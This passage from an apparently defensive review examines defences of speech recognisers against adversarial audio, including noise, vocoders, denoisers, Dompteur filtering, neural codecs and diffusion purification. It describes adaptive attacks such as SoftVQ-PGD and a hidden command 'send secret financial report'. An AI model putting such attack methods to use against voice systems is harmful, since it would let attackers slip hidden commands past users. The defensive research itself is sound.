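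They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is about 14 dB below speech of typical loudness. Noise a tenth as strong had little effect, and noise ten times as strong ruined both recognisers' transcripts. They also retrained both recognisers on speech with random noise of varying strength. The table shows the results under Qin and colleagues' two-stage attack.

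| Recogniser and defence | WER, no attack | WER under attack | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, no defence | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, noise added | 20.9% | 98.8% | 80.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, trained on noise | 13.2% | 97.2% | 82.6% |
| DeepSpeech 2, both | 14.7% | 97.0% | 86.7% |
| Transformer, no defence | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Transformer, noise added | 11.9% | 103.0% | 24.7% |
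| Transformer, trained on noise | 5.6% | 99.7% | 12.6% |
| Transformer, both | 5.6% | 98.7% | 26.4% |

The defence kept most of the attacker's words out of DeepSpeech 2's transcripts, but about three-quarters or more still appeared in the transformer's. Neither recogniser recovered the true transcript.

This difference may come from the attack settings rather than the architectures. On DeepSpeech 2, the added noise was about as strong as the perturbation, but the attack on the transformer started from a much higher limit on perturbation size. Żelasko and colleagues describe the transformer's perturbations as high in magnitude, and a louder perturbation is more likely to survive the same amount of random noise. The transfer results are consistent with this difference in magnitude. Perturbations computed on the transformer raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate to 81.2%, while those computed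 on DeepSpeech 2 raised the transformer's to only 17.9%.

The defence helped the transformer more than DeepSpeech 2 when the attacker used FGSM. At a limit of 0.01, adding noise during both training and use reduced the transformer's error rate from 65.3% to 16.4%, and DeepSpeech 2's from 77.9% to 69.1%. The same defence can therefore help either recogniser more, depending on the attack.

Żelasko and colleagues don't state whether the attacker accounted for the added noise. In Joshi and colleagues' tests on a hybrid HMM recogniser, the attacker did account for it, and weaker noise made a long targeted attack more successful.

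### Training on noisy speech

Pizzi and colleagues tested whether ordinary training for noisy rooms also helps against attacks. They trained three versions of each of their four recognisers: one on clean speech, one with recordings sped up or slowed down by 5%, and one with speed changes, background noise and echoes. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on each version with full access to its weights. This made the attack adaptive, because the defence consists only of those weights.

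The table compares the clean version with the one that had all three kinds of augmentation.

| Recogniser | WER on noisy speech | Targets produced exactly | Perturbation's peak below the speech's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 5,000 word pieces | 19.5% → 11.5% | 88.3% → 74.0% | 27.2 → 23.9 dB |
| Recurrent, 1,000 word pieces | 21.1% → 14.4% | 98.3% → 96.0% | 42.0 → 37.7 dB |
| Transformer | 19.9% → 18.9% | 100% → 100% | 56.3 → 54.9 dB |
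| wav2vec 2.0 | 5.4% → 5.1% | 100% → 100% | 35.4 → 35.4 dB |

Augmentation improved the two recurrent recognisers most on noisy speech, and they were the only ones on which the attack then failed more often. Attacks on them needed perturbations about 1.5 and 1.7 times as large as before. The transformer and wav2vec 2.0 barely improved on noisy speech, so it is unsurprising that they gained little protection. Pizzi and colleagues point out that these two rely more on pretrained parts, which augmentation may not change much. The difference in protection may therefore not be due to architecture.

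They conclude that noise augmentation made every recogniser they tested more robust, but their figures for wav2vec 2.0 don't support this. The attack on wav2vec 2.0 first produced the target after 155 steps without augmentation and after 158 with it.

Training with speed changes alone had a much larger effect on wav2vec 2.0. The attack took 343 steps and needed a perturbation nearly 6 dB louder, but this gain disappeared when training also included noise and echoes. This has no obvious explanation and may be an accident of training. If so, the smaller increases in perturbation loudness for the recurrent recognisers could be accidents too. The fall from 88.3% to 74.0% is the best evidence of a real benefit, though it comes from one trained version of each kind.

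### Rebuilding the sound

To defend a recogniser, Żelasko and colleagues reduced each incoming recording to a spectrogram, which records the loudness of each frame in a limited number of frequency bands. They then rebuilt the sound with WaveGAN, a vocoder that generates a waveform from the spectrogram. The rebuilt recording should contain the same words but lose the fine detail of the perturbation. They trained WaveGAN on 100,000 LibriSpeech recordings, together with a second network whose task was to distinguish real speech from generated speech.

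| Recogniser and defence | WER, no attack | WER, PGD at 0.01 | WER, targeted attack | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder | 14.1% | 38.4% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder and noise training | 17.0% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| DeepSpeech 2, the same under adaptive attack | 17.5% | 76.7% | 97.6% | 93.0% |
| Transformer, vocoder | 5.3% | 19.6% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| Transformer, vocoder and noise training | 5.2% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 101.7% |

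The vocoder kept the attacker's sentence out of the transcripts from both DeepSpeech 2 and the transformer, which noise alone had not done for the transformer. It also recovered about half of the true words on DeepSpeech 2 and a larger share on the transformer.

Combining the vocoder with noise training worked much better on the transformer than on DeepSpeech 2. On DeepSpeech 2, it raised the error rate on normal speech to 17.0%, and Żelasko and colleagues suspected that the vocoder's distortions were to blame. When they retrained DeepSpeech 2 on speech rebuilt by the vocoder, the rate fell to 11.3%. At least part of the gap between the two recognisers therefore came from their training data.

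The table's results for non-adaptive attacks assume that the attacker doesn't have the vocoder. In the adaptive attack, the gradient passes through both the recogniser and the vocoder, and the recogniser recovers almost none of the true transcript. Żelasko and colleagues ran this test only on DeepSpeech 2, because the larger transformer would have required too much computation. There is no evidence that the transformer would have resisted the attack better.

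The adaptive attack still failed to produce its target sentence, with a target WER of 93.0%. But its first stage, which searches for the target, ran for at most 100 steps on DeepSpeech 2. A longer search through the vocoder might have succeeded, as longer searches did more often on the undefended hybrid recogniser.

### Training a denoiser against adaptive attacks

Joshi and colleagues assumed from the start that the attacker knows the defence. They placed a denoiser, a small convolutional network, in front of their hybrid HMM recogniser. They first trained the denoiser on pairs of attacked and clean recordings to turn the attacked version into the clean one.

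An adaptive attacker can compute a gradient through this denoiser as easily as through the recogniser. Joshi and colleagues therefore went on to use the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, computing each new attack through both networks together. They trained both networks on these attacks in one version and only the denoiser in another.

The table gives the results of a 500-step targeted attack on 100 recordings. All the defences also include weak random noise.

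| Defence | WER, no attack | WER, limit 0.01 | Target WER, limit 0.01 | Target WER, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.53% | 97.81% | 40.71% | 16.47% |
| Denoiser trained in advance | 4.63% | 94.05% | 55.40% | 71.96% |
| Adversarial training of the recogniser | 4.97% | 68.84% | 91.07% | 10.03% |
| Adversarial training of both | 5.17% | 62.36% | 97.94% | 48.92% |
| Adversarial training of the denoiser only | 5.70% | 25.40% | 100.05% | 93.23% |

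The denoiser trained in advance gave almost no protection for the true transcript. Training only the denoiser against adaptive attacks worked best, although it changed fewer weights. Joshi and colleagues had expected this version to train more efficiently because the denoiser is much smaller than the recogniser. They also wanted to avoid overfitting the recogniser to attacked speech.

Testing only with short attacks would have hidden most of the difference between the two training methods. After seven steps at a limit of 0.01, the error rate was 12.19% when both networks were trained on the attacks and 10.29% when only the denoiser was. After 500 steps, the rates were 62.36% and 25.40%.

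At the higher limit, adversarial training of the recogniser alone gave the attacker more control than no defence did, lowering the target WER to 10.03%. The recogniser had been trained on perturbations of at most 0.02 per sample, and its protection evidently didn't extend to changes five times as large.

The best result may also overstate how well the defence works. At a limit of 0.1, a single FGSM step raised the best-defended system's error rate to 90.05%, while 500 steps of PGD raised it to 82.84%. The greater damage from a single step is a warning sign of gradient masking, but not proof, because both attacks aimed at a target sentence.

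Joshi and colleagues tested only the hybrid HMM recogniser, but adversarial training can also protect other architectures. The TransferBreaker defence, which also relies on it, protected Whisper and CTC models about equally well against attacks generated using their public versions.

### Making the attack audible

A different approach is to accept that attacks will succeed and make sure people can hear them. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) did this for Kaldi, the hybrid HMM toolkit, using the same kind of hearing model that earlier attacks had used to hide perturbations.

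Their system, Dompteur, removes frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which speech hardly needs. It also removes every part of the sound that people can't hear. At each moment n and frequency k, it keeps the sound only if

S(n, k) > H(n, k) + Φ

Here S is the level of the sound, H is the hearing threshold given the other sounds present, and Φ is a margin that the developer chooses. If a loud vowel raises the threshold at some frequency to 30 dB, a margin of 0 dB removes everything at that frequency up to 30 dB, and a margin of 6 dB removes everything up to 36 dB.

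Eisenhofer and colleagues then trained Kaldi from scratch on the filtered speech to produce Dompteur. Unmodified Kaldi got 5.90% of words wrong on normal speech but 8.74% on filtered speech, so it had been relying partly on sounds that people can't hear. Dompteur got 6.10% wrong on filtered speech and only 6.33% on unfiltered speech, which suggests it had learned to ignore the inaudible part.

The adaptive attack extended the psychoacoustic attack on Kaldi so that the gradient passed through both filters, and it did not limit the perturbation's loudness. The researchers hid the target phrase "send secret financial report" in 50 recordings of about five seconds each. For each recording, they tried four step sizes and kept the quietest successful result. They measured loudness by the segmental SNR, which averages the signal-to-noise ratio over 16-millisecond segments.

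| System under attack | Successes out of 50 | Average segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without hearing thresholds | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with hearing thresholds | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 dB | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 dB | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 dB | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 dB | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 dB | 0 | |

The paper emphasises that attackers had to add 24.33 dB more noise on average against Dompteur. That average comes from comparing 37 successes on Kaldi with only two on Dompteur at a margin of 12 dB. The result at 6 dB is better evidence, because the attack still succeeded on 46 recordings but the perturbation was typically louder than the speech.

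The attacks at 12 and 14 dB probably failed because the search got stuck. A successful input must exist, since an attacker with no noise limit could always substitute a spoken command, as Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge. The filter can cause the search to get stuck because the gradient is zero for every component it removes, even if making that component slightly louder would bring it above the cut-off. An attack that used a smoother approximation of the filter might find quieter perturbations.

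In an online listening test, 355 people rated the quality of original and altered recordings. They could clearly hear the attacks on Dompteur, which they rated worse than attacks on ordinary Kaldi. The test didn't measure whether anyone could make out the hidden command. Stronger filtering also reduces accuracy. At a margin of 14 dB, the error rate on normal speech was 7.83%.

Eisenhofer and colleagues write that their filters can work with any recogniser. Nothing in the design depends on an HMM, but they tested the filters only on Kaldi. A developer would also have to retrain the recogniser on filtered speech, which would be expensive for a model such as Whisper.

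### Compressing speech with neural codecs

A neural audio codec compresses speech into a short list of codes and then rebuilds the sound. It resembles the vocoder, but the codes come from fixed tables called codebooks. The first codebook gives a rough value, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error.

Suppose the value to encode is 0.73 and the first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1. The nearest entry is 0.5, which leaves a remainder of 0.23. If the second codebook contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2, it adds 0.2, and the codec stores 0.7. A perturbation that shifts the value to 0.74 is removed because it gives the same codes. Real codecs do this with vectors instead of single numbers. Using more codebooks makes the sound more faithful, but more of the perturbation may survive.

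In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) tested three neural codecs and the older compression formats MP3 and Opus with the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They scaled each recording to a peak of 1 and ran untargeted attacks for 100 steps. In the table, the ordinary attack is computed without the codec. The adaptive attack runs the codec but computes the gradient as if the codec left the sound unchanged, the approach that Athalye and colleagues used against rounding. The first row has no compression to adapt to, so it gives ordinary PGD at both limits.

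| Compression | Whisper, ordinary attack, limit 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, ordinary attack, limit 0.001 | Whisper, adaptive attack, limit 0.01 | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive attack, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% | 82.1% | 23.2% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% | 104.7% | 24.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 10.0% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
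| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% | 10.8% | 7.8% |

At the lower limit, MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's error rate but raised that of wav2vec 2.0 by more than half. The attack had done so little harm to wav2vec 2.0 that the damage from heavy compression probably outweighed any benefit. The neural codecs preserved the speech better and helped both recognisers.

The neural codecs also appear to hold up well against the adaptive attack, but Prescott and colleagues show that this attack was weak. It barely increased the loss it was trying to maximise. They therefore designed a better one, SoftVQ-PGD, which replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average:

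wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / τ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / τ)

Here dⱼ is the distance from the value to entry j, and τ controls how evenly the weight spreads over the entries. In the example above, with τ at 0.1, the first codebook turns 0.73 into about 0.722 and 0.74 into about 0.735. A small change in the input now produces a small change in the output, so the attacker gets a useful gradient. The attack lowers τ as it runs, which brings the average closer to the real codec's output. The final test always uses the real codec.

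SoftVQ-PGD caused substantially more errors than either of the other attacks when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had often seemed best under the ordinary attack, but that advantage largely disappeared for both recognisers under SoftVQ-PGD, and the effect of adding codebooks varied with the combination of codec and recogniser. A developer who chose the number of codebooks based on results under the ordinary attack would be relying on protection that a better-informed attacker could remove. Even SoftVQ-PGD isn't a worst case, because Prescott and colleagues used the same schedule for τ throughout and tested no targeted attacks.

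### Purifying speech with diffusion models

Diffusion purification combines random noise with a denoiser. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic sound by removing it in small steps. To clean a recording x, the defence first adds noise for a few steps:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ × x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) × ε

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The model then reverses the same number of steps, ideally leaving clean speech.

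*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* introduced AudioPure, a method of this kind, and tested it against adaptive attacks that compute the full gradient, but only on single-word commands. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the method to whole sentences on DeepSpeech. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 900 recordings, then purified the attacked audio with two steps of noise.

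| Length of recording | Attack success | Character accuracy, normal speech | Character accuracy, attacked speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | 71.3% → 0% | 78.0% → 65.3% | 19.4% → 45.8% |
| 3–4 seconds | 90.7% → 0% | 86.0% → 67.3% | 20.6% → 39.7% |
| 6–7 seconds | 94.3% → 0% | 86.1% → 64.8% | 24.7% → 40.1% |

With this defence, DeepSpeech never wrote the attacker's exact sentence. The paper calls the defence complete, which is true only in that sense, because more than half of the characters in the transcripts of attacked recordings were still wrong. Accuracy on normal speech also fell by 13 to 21 percentage points.

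The attacker also didn't know about the purifier. With Kühne and colleagues' settings, one step of the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same strength Żelasko and colleagues used for smoothing, and two steps add about 0.017. Much weaker noise is known to break standard Carlini-Wagner perturbations, so a 0% attack success rate is weak evidence of how the purifier would perform against an attacker who prepares for it.

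In *WavePurifier*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of purification for longer speech on two recognisers and four commercial services. It works on the spectrogram and purifies some frequency bands more strongly than others. They report lower error rates than seven earlier defences and found that the same settings worked across three attacks. Their threat model covers attacks on the recogniser but not attackers who compute the perturbation through the purifier.

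They also offer a proof that adding noise removes perturbations. If a clean recording and its attacked version receive the same random noise, the difference between them after t steps is √ᾱₜ × p, where p is the original perturbation. After enough steps, both this difference and the speech shrink to nothing. After the two steps that Kühne and colleagues used, the perturbation is still more than 99.9% of its original size. At that setting, the defence has to work by masking the perturbation with noise, and it relies on the model not restoring it.

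Purification can also interfere with other safeguards. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that purification tuned to recover words can erase the subtle traces that reveal synthetic speech.

Kühne and colleagues also used their purifier to detect attacks. Their detector compares DeepSpeech's transcripts before and after purification and flags the recording if more than 57% of the characters differ. It caught 94% to 98% of the attacks, though the attacker was again not adaptive. It also flagged 19% to 24% of ordinary recordings, so a voice assistant that refused every flagged recording would reject about one in five genuine requests.
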